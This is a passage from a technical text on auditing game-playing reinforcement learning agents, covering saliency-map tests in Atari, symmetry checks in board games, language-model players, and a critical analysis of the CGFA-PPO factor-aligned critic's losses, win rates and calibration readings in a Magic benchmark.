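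The 2025 and 2026 studies are hard to compare, so the loss of only 7% for PPO trained from pixels may not contradict the large losses reported in 2025. The 2026 agents trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million, and the variations may have differed. The 2025 human comparison also deliberately used variations on which agents did badly.

The averaging can also hide failures. Derstroff and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the results and averages the rest. If an agent loses all its performance in two games out of ten and none in the other eight, the interquartile mean shows no loss. This is a sensible way to keep a few extreme scores from dominating a comparison of training methods, but an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to examine those two games first.

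Shuffling may also impair the agents in the Magic benchmark, which use an ordinary network too. The damage may well be smaller than in Atari, because cards appear in many different places in the hand during training, while an Atari object probably keeps much the same place in the list. An auditor can test this by swapping two cards, as in the control described earlier.

### Earlier experiments in Breakout and Amidar

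Before these large collections of altered games existed, researchers often explained an agent's moves with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three had any further experimental support. For one of the three, that support was more saliency maps from several runs of the same game.

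Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained themselves. The first concerned the Breakout tactic of digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them. The saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. The researchers moved the brick pattern sideways, which should not have mattered to an agent that aims at tunnels. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The map therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

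The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The score does not affect which moves are good, but because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, kept it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each change.

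All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most harm. The agent was evidently responding to the score, which it should have ignored. The saliency maps, however, hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. Someone looking only at the maps would have seen that the score had some influence, but not which changes to it would ruin the agent's play.

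The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. If so, an enemy should become more salient as it gets closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

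For one enemy, the correlation with distance was −0.275 in ordinary play, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷, and −0.028 after the intervention. The slopes were −0.008 and −0.011, so the estimated effect of distance did not shrink, and the correlation was weaker because the experimental results were more scattered. The intervention therefore did not show that the original correlation was false. Atrey and colleagues reject the explanation mainly because the effect was very small by either method.

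The enemy test also measured only the saliency maps. An agent could avoid nearby enemies even if they were no more salient than distant ones. Testing whether it does would require moving an enemy and recording the agent's action probabilities. Only the experiment with the displayed score measured the effect on the agent's play.

### Symmetry checks in board games

Board games allow some checks that need neither a causal model nor an expert. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. Reflecting the board from left to right changes nothing of importance, so if we number the columns 0 to 6, a good policy should treat column c in one position like column 6 − c in the other:

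$$\pi(c\mid s)=\pi(6-c\mid \text{mirror}(s)).$$

If a player chooses column 1 with probability 0.6 and column 5 of the reflected board with probability 0.2, it is responding to something other than strategy. It may not lose any games because of this, since other moves may be just as good. But if one of the two choices is clearly worse, the auditor has found a mistake without knowing the best move.

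The same check works in chess as long as neither side can still castle. Castling breaks the symmetry because the king does not start in the middle of the board. Another check in chess tests the critic, or whatever other part of the program estimates the chance of winning. If there is only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win, so the estimate should be the same before and after. A policy may still choose good moves when these estimates are inconsistent.

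Symmetry checks cannot detect a shortcut that is symmetrical. Player B would pass any test that rearranged the creatures on the table, because it ignores its life total in every arrangement. An auditor still needs a test that changes the life total.

### Language-model players

A language model can play a game from a written description of the position. Its designers can't easily list its inputs, but an auditor can edit the description and compare the answers. The auditor has to separate the effects of changing the description's content from the effects of changing its wording or layout. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that uses records of past choices and their scores. Its tasks are similar to the decision a player faces when reading a table of moves and payoffs, though they are not games.

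Suppose the record lists action A with a score of 0.9, followed by action B with a score of 0.1. A model that chooses A may be choosing the action with the higher score, the action named "A" or the first action listed. Three edits to the record distinguish these rules.

| Rule | Exchange the scores | Exchange the order of the two records | Exchange the names everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Switches | Same action | Same action |
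| The name "A" | Same action | Same action | Switches |
| First on the list | Same action | Switches | Same action |

Changing the names everywhere includes changing them in the menu from which the model makes its next choice. If the auditor changed them only in the record, the scores would belong to different actions, and a model that follows the scores should switch actions.

Xu and colleagues report that language models changed their decisions when the researchers reassigned scores to different actions, but not when they reordered the complete records, as a sound decision-maker would. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra read 24 earlier results and then chose among four ways of collecting data for a classification task. These results don't show that the models would respond correctly to payoffs in a game, where the best choice may depend on an opponent who has seen the same payoffs.

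The method also allows for models that give different answers to the same question. If a model chooses A 70% of the time, two independent answers will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, even if nothing has changed. Xu and colleagues therefore ask each question twice and calculate

$$T = \text{disagreement between versions} - \text{average disagreement within a version}.$$

With two possible actions, T is the square of the change in probability. If an edit lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.7 to 0.3, T is 0.4², or 0.16, and answers to the two versions disagree 58% of the time. A change of 10 percentage points gives a T of only 0.01, and an auditor would need many answers to detect it.

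When the player is a language model, the auditor also has to check whether the model itself chose the move. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied Connect Four players based on the language model Qwen. In one pair of games, two of these players reached the same position after 18 moves, with four columns open, two of which won immediately. One player took a winning column. The other proposed a full column and used up its three attempts, so the surrounding program chose a legal column for it. That move missed the win, and the player went on to lose.

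An auditor who recorded only the final move would be measuring the surrounding program. Editing the position might change that move simply because a different column was full. The record should therefore include the model's original proposal, any further attempts and the move played, with illegal proposals counted as a separate result.

Luan and colleagues also replayed the lost games with a rule that takes an immediate win whenever the surrounding program has to choose. The rule turned 20 recorded losses into wins. All 20 involved the same board position, reached by two trained versions of the player, so they count as one case when judging how the players handle different positions.

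## Training a critic with one output for each strategic variable

The tests described so far vary the position given to a trained agent. A designer who wants an agent to be easier to audit can also train it with a factor-aligned critic, which has one output for each strategic variable.

### Splitting the reward into parts

The idea began as a way to learn faster. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used a game in which an agent collects fruit on a 10 × 10 grid, with five fruits spread over ten possible places. A network with one output has to estimate the total reward for every arrangement of fruit. They gave the network ten outputs instead, each estimating only the reward from fruit at one place, which depends on little more than where the agent is. In general, the reward is a sum of n parts, each part has its own estimate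 Q_k, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k(s,a),\qquad Q_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}Q_k(s,a).$$

In Ms. Pac-Man, where every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own part of the critic, the agent scored 25,304 points from the usual start, compared with a human score of 15,693 and 6,673 for the best earlier program. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the designers also told the agent which objects were on the screen and what each was worth.

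Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting one action's estimates from the other's, part by part. Suppose that attacking beats holding back by 0.08 on board strength, 0.05 on cards and 0.02 on tempo, but loses by 0.10 on life. A short explanation keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the losses, here board strength and cards, which add up to 0.13. It also includes the loss on life, because board strength alone would not have made up for it.

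Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the 2017 method can give false explanations. Each output estimates how much of one part of the reward an agent could collect if it pursued only that part from the next step on, but the real agent pursues the total. In a small grid game, their agent stood directly below a treasure chest worth 15 points. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but the agent repeatedly walked into the wall on its right until time ran out. The treasure output was about right. The gold output, however, added the value of some gold elsewhere on the map to every move that kept the episode going, even though the agent could not have earned both amounts on any single route.

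The remedy is to find the best next action for the total and to update every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_k Q_k(s',a'),\qquad Q_k(s,a)\leftarrow r_k+\gamma\,Q_k(s',a^{+}),$$

where s′ is the next state, r_k the reward just received for part k, and γ the discount on later rewards, a number slightly below 1. (The arrow means that the estimate moves some way towards the value on the right.) Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that with a table of values and enough experience, this rule finds the best policy and the correct estimate for each part.

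### How much each part affects the choice

A part can make up most of the value of a position and still have no bearing on the move. Take these invented estimates:

| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Board strength | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Life contributes far more to both totals, but without it attacking would still be better. Without board strength, the agent would hold back.

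MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this comparison into a measure called influence. Their agents control robots and spacecraft, so an action is a set of continuous quantities such as motor forces. The influence of a part is the distance between the adjustment that the full critic would make to the chosen action and the adjustment it would make with that part removed:

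$$I_k(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg k}(s,a)\big\rVert .$$

Here ∇_a Q is the direction in which changing the action raises the estimated value fastest, Q_¬k is the total without part k, and λ is the size of the adjustment.

Researchers used a critic with several outputs to study a two-legged robot that had to walk across obstacles. The outputs showed that, early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. A critic with one output would have shown only that the robot was doing badly. The researchers then trained robots with the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raised it to normal over time. These robots made more progress early in training.

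Calculating influence requires estimating the value of each action, including those the agent did not take, but PPO's critic estimates only the value of the position. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the link between the parts and the policy's decisions is weaker in methods that improve the policy from recorded returns, as PPO largely does.

Reward decomposition has since become a common tool. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an agent by the rewards it expects, particularly through decomposition. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that has a separate advantage for each part of the reward, computes a policy update from each advantage, and adds the updates together.

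Adding them up loses the connection between each one and the actions it concerns. A 2023 design by Hu and colleagues, which robot-tlab's *RL Baseline (FPPO)* reproduces, keeps some of that connection for a robot with 13 joints and other moving parts. A learned matrix records which of eight rewards each moving part affects, so a reward for the gripper's position need not alter how the robot turns its head. A Magic agent picks one action at a time from a list, so its actions have no separate parts to match with rewards.

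### Factor rewards and what they add up to

Causal Graph-Factored Advantage PPO, or CGFA-PPO, is the agent that da Costa Cunha and colleagues built to use the causal model in their Magic benchmark. It keeps PPO's policy and ordinary critic and adds six outputs to the critic, one for each factor that feeds into win probability in the causal model. These symbols recur below, with k standing for one of the K = 6 factors and t for one decision:

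| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ_k(s) | Value of factor k in position s, such as a life buffer of +3 |
| r_k,t | Factor reward: the change in factor k after decision t |
| G_k,t | Factor return: the discounted sum of factor rewards from decision t on |
| V_k(s) | The critic's estimate of the factor return from position s |
| A_k,t | Factor advantage: G_k,t minus V_k(s_t) |
| ε_k,t | Change in factor k according to the causal model |
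| w_k | Weight of factor k in the mixture |
| g(s) | Gate: the share of the factored advantage in the blend, between 0 and 1 |

An update begins with 2,048 decisions of play. After each one, the program records the factor rewards

$$r_{k,t}=\phi_k(s_{t+1})-\phi_k(s_t),$$

and then computes

$$G_{k,t}=\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}\,r_{k,t+i},\qquad A_{k,t}=G_{k,t}-V_k(s_t).$$

Suppose the life buffer goes from 3 to 3, −1, 4 and finally 12 as the game ends. The factor rewards are 0, −4, 5 and 8, which add up to 9, the difference between 12 and 3. The intermediate values always cancel in this way. If T is the end of the game and there is no discounting (γ = 1),

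$$G_{k,t}=\big(\phi_k(s_{t+1})-\phi_k(s_t)\big)+\dots+\big(\phi_k(s_T)-\phi_k(s_{T-1})\big)=\phi_k(s_T)-\phi_k(s_t).$$

A factor's return is thus its final value minus its present value. The present value is the same whatever the agent does next, and an accurate critic already allows for it, so the advantage reduces to

$$A_{k,t}=\phi_k(s_T)-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_k(s_T)\mid s_t\big],$$

where the last term is the average final value of the factor in games that continue from s_t. The factor channel therefore rewards an action for ending the game with more of the factor than expected, whether or not the agent wins.

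For the life buffer, this partly rewards wins, because the loser usually finishes at zero life. But a win at 1 life gives a final buffer of +1, a win at 20 life gives +20, and a defeat with the opponent at 1 life gives −1. The narrow win is therefore 19 points worse than the comfortable one and only two points better than the narrow defeat. An agent that followed this factor alone would choose a slow plan with a larger average final buffer over a risky attack that wins more often.

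Removal availability is worse, because casting the last removal spell in hand lowers it from 1 to 0. Unless the player draws another before the game ends, the cast registers as a loss in this output. The benefits of destroying a creature can appear in the outputs for board pressure and card advantage, but only to the extent that they last until the end of the game.

The benchmark also offers a similar-looking shaped reward, which adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward at each step, where Φ is a weighted sum of mana and four of the factors. Its designers rely on a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. In a game that ends, the proof holds only if Φ is zero at the end. Without discounting, the rewards added from step t onward then sum to −Φ(s_t), whatever action the agent takes now. Factor returns include the final value, so they favour some actions over others.

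With discounting, the return is a weighted average of the factor's future values minus its present value. For n remaining decisions,

$$G_{k,t}=\gamma^{\,n-1}\phi_k(s_T)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{\,j-1}\phi_k(s_{t+j})-\phi_k(s_t).$$

The benchmark uses γ = 0.995. With 100 decisions left, the final value gets 61% of the weight and the intermediate values get the rest, so the agent also gains from holding a lead before the end.

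To evaluate an action without waiting for the game to end, the program uses the recorded changes for the near future and relies increasingly on V_k after that, as PPO programs usually do. With the benchmark's settings, a surprise 12 decisions later counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a turn takes 10 to 20 decisions. If V_k is still inaccurate, the factor advantages mostly reflect what happened this turn and the next.

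In reward decomposition, the fruit rewards sum to the whole reward, so they account for everything the agent is trying to achieve. The six Magic factor rewards are additional goals that do not sum to the reward for winning, so a life advantage is not the share of an attack's benefit that comes from life. However, CGFA-PPO avoids the mistake that sent the grid agent into the wall, because all six outputs estimate what happens under the policy the agent is using.

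### Blending the advantages

PPO needs a single advantage for each action. CGFA-PPO forms a weighted sum of the six factor advantages and blends it with the ordinary advantage A:

$$A^{\text{used}}_t=\big(1-g(s_t)\big)A_t+g(s_t)\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_kA_{k,t},\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}} .$$

The six numbers β_k start as the weights from the causal model's win-probability formula, and the second equation turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. A small network computes the gate g from the critic's internal features. The gate starts at 0.5. When g is 0, the agent learns exactly as in ordinary PPO, and when g is 1, it learns only from the factors.

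The conversion to w_k removes much of the information in the original weights. In the earlier examples, the largest made-up weight (0.5) was five times the smallest (0.1). After conversion, it is only about one and a half times the smallest. A factor associated with losing has a negative weight but would still get a positive w_k, so the agent would earn credit for increasing it.

Suppose the agent has just attacked, and the ordinary critic judges that the attack turned out slightly badly, with an advantage of −0.10. The factor advantages are invented, and the weights are the converted ones:

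| Factor | Weight w_k | Advantage A_k | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card advantage | 0.15 | +0.5 | +0.075 |
| Board pressure | 0.14 | −1.0 | −0.140 |
| Tempo | 0.19 | +0.1 | +0.019 |
| Life buffer | 0.14 | +3.0 | +0.420 |
| Threat density | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal availability | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.374 |

With the gate at 0.5, the blended advantage is

$$0.5\times(-0.10)+0.5\times0.374=+0.137 .$$

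The ordinary critic alone would have made the attack less likely, but the blend makes it more likely, as it does for any gate value above about 0.21.

The result depends heavily on the units. If we measure life as a fraction of the starting 20 points, the life advantage is 0.15 instead of 3, the factored sum drops to −0.025, and the blend drops to about −0.06. The attack then becomes less likely again, even though the game is the same. The benchmark rescales the factors when it fits the win-probability weights, but its equations for the factor rewards use the unscaled values. If the program also uses unscaled values for the rewards, life and board pressure, which can reach several points, will tend to outweigh tempo and threat density, which never exceed 1.

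Before using the blended advantages, the program rescales them across all 2,048 decisions to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An action's probability therefore tends to rise if its blended advantage is above the batch average.

### The calibration loss and the total objective

The program then makes ten passes through the recorded decisions in batches of 256, which gives 80 small adjustments to the network. Each adjustment lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the designers want. For the factor outputs, it is the average squared error:

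$$L_{\text{factor}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{mean}_t\big(G_{k,t}-V_k(s_t)\big)^2 .$$

The calibration loss brings in the causal model. It is the average calibration of the six factor outputs, with a minus sign so that a higher correlation means a lower loss:

$$L_{\text{cal}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{corr}_t\big(A_{k,t},\varepsilon_{k,t}\big).$$

(The program also adds a small constant to the denominator of each correlation, to avoid dividing by zero when a factor hardly changes.) The total objective is

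$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+c_vL_{\text{value}}-c_HL_{\text{ent}}+c_fL_{\text{factor}}+c_cL_{\text{cal}}-c_eL_{\text{gate}} .$$

L_PPO is the negative of PPO's usual clipped objective, computed with the blended advantage. L_value is the ordinary critic's squared error, and L_ent measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the legal actions. L_gate is largest when the gate is near 0.5, so including it would discourage the gate from settling at either extreme. The coefficients c_f, c_c and c_e are fixed, with defaults of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the gate term is off by default. The entropy coefficient c_H falls from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

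The two losses for the factor outputs can conflict. The factor returns come from games already played, so within an update the only way to improve the correlation is to change V_k, and the change that raises the correlation most need not be the one that makes V_k most accurate. Which loss has more influence again depends on units. A typical error of 5 life points adds about 2.1 to the total loss, while the entire calibration term can never add or subtract more than 0.1. A typical tempo error of 0.2 adds only 0.0033, and raising the tempo correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 subtracts 0.005. Training could therefore reduce the total loss more by distorting the tempo estimate than by making it perfect.

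It is also unclear what trains the weights and the gate. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe both as learnable, and the gate as a way for the agent to judge in each position whether to trust the causal signal. But neither appears in the losses for the critic's outputs or for calibration, and the gate's own loss term is off by default, which leaves only L_PPO to train them. PPO programs usually treat the advantages as fixed numbers during an update, and the published algorithm computes the blend before it starts adjusting the parameters. In that case nothing trains the β's, and the gate's output can change only because its input features change.

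If the code does adjust the weights and the gate through L_PPO, training would favour the factors that agree with the change already under way in the policy, because the loss falls when the blended advantage is high for actions whose probability has just gone up. Those factors may not be the ones that help the policy win.

Either way, the factor outputs act on the policy only through training. Changing w_k in a finished agent would not alter any of its moves. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, built a closer connection. Their agent controls a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk in eight directions, and a single set of weights combines both the parts of the critic and the parts of the policy:

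$$Q(s,a)=\sum_kG_k\,\phi_k(s,a),\qquad \mu(s)=\sum_kG_k\,Y_k(s),$$

where μ is the chosen action, each Y_k is a simple policy of its own, and G_k and φ_k here stand for the shared weights and the parts of the critic. Changing the weights in a trained robot altered its direction and speed in a regular way. The agent did about as well with shared weights as with separate ones for critic and policy. The parts have no names given in advance, however, so an auditor would still have to work out what each one stands for.

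### Win rates on the five decks

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained PPO and CGFA-PPO twice on each deck. The table gives the share of games won, with random play and the hand-written scripts for comparison.

| Deck | Random | Script | PPO | CGFA-PPO | CGFA-PPO minus PPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono-Red Aggro | 34.4% | 78.3% | 67.8% | 70.6% | +2.8 |
| Boros Convoke | 37.2% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 53.3% | −3.9 |
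| Dimir Midrange | 27.2% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 50.0% | −2.2 |
| Azorius Control | 11.7% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 25.6% | +5.0 |
| Domain Ramp | 7.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 12.2% | −8.3 |

CGFA-PPO did better on two decks and worse on three, and its average was 1.3 points lower. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues say that improvements in win rate depend on the deck. They call the agent a secondary contribution of the benchmark and put more emphasis on what the factor outputs show during training.

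Every win rate in the table is a multiple of 1/180 after rounding, so each probably comes from 180 games. If so, CGFA-PPO leads by five games on Mono-Red and trails by 15 on Domain Ramp, where the gap is largest. It may trail there because the deck spends its early turns building up mana, which is not among the six factors, and every extra land lowers threat density. But with two training runs, the gap may just as well be due to chance.

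### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component of a method and repeats the training to find out what that component contributes. The benchmark's ablations all use the Mono-Red deck. The last column gives the number of wins, assuming 180 games.

| Agent | Win rate | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| CGFA-PPO without calibration loss | 73.3% | 132 |
| CGFA-PPO, complete | 70.6% | 127 |
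| CGFA-PPO without the gate | 70.6% | 127 |
| CGFA-PPO with the ordinary critic only | 69.4% | 125 |
| PPO | 68.3% | 123 |
| PPO with a causal world model | 25.6% | 46 |

The top five agents are within nine wins of each other. Even without variation between training runs of the same method, the difference between two of their win rates would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The results therefore give no evidence that any of the components improves play. They also don't show that the calibration loss harms play, although the agent trained without it won the most games.

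The version with only the ordinary critic otherwise has the same design as CGFA-PPO. It won two fewer games than the complete agent, so the factor advantages made almost no difference to the result in these runs, though they may still have changed how the agent plays.

The last agent in the table pairs PPO with a second network that learns to predict how actions will change the causal variables and the chance of winning. It won 25.6% of its games, while random play won 35.0% in the same comparison. Its win rate was more than 40 percentage points below plain PPO's, a gap that sampling error cannot explain. Adding a causal model to an agent can therefore make it much worse, but the win rate alone does not show whether the fault lies in the model's predictions or in how the agent uses them.

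### Playing against unseen opponents

An agent that has learned what causes wins should do better against an unfamiliar opponent. To test this, da Costa Cunha and colleagues left one opposing deck out of training at a time and then had the agent play against it. They report results for agents playing Mono-Red, but their paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for CGFA-PPO.

| Agent and source of the figures | Familiar opponents | Unseen opponents | Change (points) |
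|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, both tables | 76.1% | 80.8% | +4.7 |
| CGFA-PPO, main transfer table | 72.6% | 76.8% | +4.2 |
| CGFA-PPO, full list in the appendix | 78.3% | 75.8% | −2.5 |

In the main table, both agents did better against unseen opponents than against familiar ones, and PPO was ahead of CGFA-PPO against both. In the appendix, CGFA-PPO was ahead against familiar opponents but fell behind against unseen ones. The appendix figures for both agents are consistent with 180 games against familiar opponents and 120 against unseen ones. The main table's figures for CGFA-PPO don't fit either number of games, so they may come from different games or a different way of averaging. PPO leads by 4 or 5 points against unseen opponents in both versions, so neither supports the idea that the factor outputs help an agent to generalise.

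Da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain that the unseen opponents were easier on the whole, so PPO's improvement against them does not mean that it played better against decks it had never met. A fairer test would be to train one agent against a given deck and another without it, then compare their win rates against that deck.

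## Whether the critic's readings describe the policy

CGFA-PPO did not win more games than plain PPO, so da Costa Cunha and colleagues base their case for it largely on its factor outputs during training. The benchmark logs four readings of these outputs at each update. All four describe the training signal, so drawing conclusions from them about how the agent plays requires a further argument.

### The four readings

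| Reading | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Correlation between a factor's advantage A_k and the change ε_k that the causal model predicts |
| Sign agreement | Share of decisions in which A_k and ε_k have the same sign, leaving out those where either is zero |
| Credit share | One factor's part of the factored advantage: $\lvert w_kA_k\rvert/\sum_j\lvert w_jA_j\rvert$ |
| Gate value | g(s), logged as a mean and a range over positions |

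In the earlier example of an attack, life contributed 0.420 to the factored advantage, and the other factors contributed 0.075, −0.140 and 0.019. The absolute values of all four add up to 0.654, so life's credit share is 64%.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues plot calibration, credit share and the gate only for the Mono-Red deck, and describe the curves in words. Several of the six correlations became positive over training, credit concentrated heavily on the life buffer, and the gate stayed active instead of closing, which would have left ordinary PPO. They call these curves the main evidence that the agent uses the causal model in an auditable way. A reader can see which factors drive the updates, whether the advantages move with the model's predictions, and whether the agent still relies on the factors at all. For a single game against Azorius Control, they also plot the predicted changes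 over the advantages turn by turn.

This argument has some merit. The factor advantages help train the policy, so the log records part of what shaped it, and plain PPO leaves no such record. A designer could use the log to notice, for example, that the removal output penalises the agent whenever it casts its last removal spell.

But a policy may not have learned what the training signal contained. In the invented game, Player B looks only at the creatures, so it attacks at 3 life and dies on the next turn. A factor-aligned critic would record a large negative life advantage for that attack. Life could therefore have a large credit share and good calibration in B's log, even though B's response to its life total is zero.

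### A built-in correlation

Even a player that ignores the factors may reach a correlation above zero. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues do not report what such a player would score. The calculations that follow are not in their paper.

The appendix defines the factor reward and the predicted change almost identically. Both are the factor's value after the decision minus its value before, but for the predicted change the program gets the two values by re-evaluating the causal model's equations. For board pressure, the equation adds up creature powers, so both definitions give the same number. The results could differ if the program predicted the next position instead of using the one the game reached, but the printed equations don't cover blocks, damage or the opponent's replies.

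The factor reward is also the first ingredient of the factor advantage. The program computes

$$A_{k,t}=\sum_{i\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^i\,\delta_{k,t+i},\qquad \delta_{k,t}=r_{k,t}+\gamma V_k(s_{t+1})-V_k(s_t),$$

where δ is the surprise at one decision and λ, set to 0.95, controls how quickly the program stops relying on recorded changes and turns to the critic's estimates. The calibration reading therefore correlates ε with a sum that already contains it.

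To find out how much correlation this produces, suppose that ε equals r exactly, that the factor critic predicts zero everywhere, and that changes in the factor at different decisions are independent with the same variance σ². Each surprise is then just the change at that decision. Writing d for γλ,

$$\text{Cov}(A_{k,t},\varepsilon_{k,t})=\sigma^2,\qquad \text{Var}(A_{k,t})=\sigma^2(1+d^2+d^4+\dots)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-d^2},$$

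$$\text{corr}(A_{k,t},\varepsilon_{k,t})=\sqrt{1-d^2}=\sqrt{1-(0.995\times0.95)^2}\approx0.33 .$$

This derivation doesn't depend on how the player chose its actions, so a policy that ignores the factor or plays at random would also get 0.33.

The assumption that the critic predicts zero can hold even after training. If changes in the factor are unpredictable and average zero, then zero is the correct estimate, and further training would not remove the correlation. The assumption of equal variance across decisions also matters little. Life totals, for example, change mostly in combat, but the reading pools many decisions and so depends on the average variance over the batch.

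The other assumptions have more effect. If neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and this correlation fades geometrically with distance, the result rises to 0.37. If the predicted and actual changes have a correlation of only 0.8, and the prediction is unrelated to later changes, the result falls to 0.26. The paper's equation for the factor return leaves out λ, although the text says the truncation is the same as for the ordinary critic. Without λ, the built-in correlation would be only 0.10.

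An inaccurate critic can lower the figure further, even below zero, so 0.33 is a point of comparison and not a minimum. Some of the reported correlations apparently began at or below zero. The simple calculation does not explain this, but large random outputs from an untrained critic might.

Sign agreement has a similar problem. Under the same assumptions, if a counter went up or down by 1 on a coin toss after every decision, its advantage and its predicted change would have the same sign about 63% of the time, not 50%. If the counter moved at only one decision in ten, they would agree about 87% of the time, because the reading leaves out decisions with no change and fewer later changes could reverse the sign.

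Surprisingly, a perfectly accurate critic would not score higher. Suppose that the agent's observation contains everything that helps to predict the factor, and that every V_k is exactly right. The surprises then average zero whatever happened before them, so later surprises are uncorrelated with the present change, and

$$\text{corr}(A_{k,t},\varepsilon_{k,t})=\text{corr}(\delta_{k,t},\varepsilon_{k,t})\,\sqrt{1-d^2}\le0.33 .$$

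A calibration of 0.6 would therefore be evidence of errors in the factor estimates, or of information missing from the observation, rather than of an unusually good critic.

### What the calibration loss can change

The calibration loss directly rewards a high correlation, so the correlation should rise during training. An auditor would want to know whether that rise involves the policy.

As noted earlier, an update can raise the correlation only by changing V_k(s), and this estimate is the same whatever action the agent takes. In a position s where the agent could either attack or hold back, the estimate cancels out of the comparison:

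$$A_k(s,\text{attack})-A_k(s,\text{hold})=G_k(\text{attack})-G_k(\text{hold}).$$

The loss can only raise or lower the advantages of attacking and holding back together, so it cannot train the critic to rate attacking as better for the life buffer.

It can still raise the correlation by making the estimates worse. Suppose the next decision will raise the life buffer by exactly 4 points in half of all positions, whatever the agent does, and will change nothing in the other half. Later events add an unpredictable swing with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6. Ignoring discounting, the correct estimates are 4 and 0. The table shows what happens if the critic misjudges only the positions before a gain.

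| Estimate before the certain gain | Error | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.32 |
| −8 | −12 | 0.71 |

The policy and the recorded games are the same in all three rows. In practice the squared-error loss would penalize such large errors, but calibration can improve without any change in play. An auditor could show this by freezing the policy and continuing to train only the factor outputs. Any further rise in calibration could not come from anything the policy had learned.

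The loss may still affect the policy indirectly, through the advantages computed in the next batch of games. An action's advantage includes a small part of the critic's estimate for the next position, and that position does depend on the action. With λ = 0.95, this estimate has a weight of about 0.05, so an estimate that is 12 points too low would reduce the action's factor advantage by 0.6 points. If the policy and critic share some layers, the loss may also change the internal features that the policy uses.

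*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) reports effects of this kind even in agents whose policy and critic had separate networks. The critic tended to bias the policy's updates in ways that made the critic's own learning easier. Some additional training goals improved the critic's predictions but risked keeping the agent from the best policy. The calibration loss could therefore change how an agent plays without making it respond to the factors as the causal model requires.

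Garcin and colleagues also explain why finding that a critic encodes a factor is weak evidence about the policy. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act well, the policy only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from those it should reject. The critic predicts the total reward, so it also needs information such as how many parts are left, which doesn't affect the present decision.

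They found a similar division in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. When the policy and critic had separate networks, the critic's internal features carried 48% less information about which action the agent had taken than a shared network's features did, while the policy's features carried 23% more. The critic's features carried 35% more information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and the policy's features carried 20% less.

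### Credit share and the gate

The concentration of credit on life may make sense for Mono-Red, since the deck contains 16 damage spells that need little mana and wins by reducing the opponent's life total quickly. It could also result from the units in which the factors are measured, as the blended advantage did. In the attack example, measuring life as a fraction of 20 points would cut its credit share from 64% to 8%. If the program doesn't rescale the factors, we would expect the same curve under either explanation.

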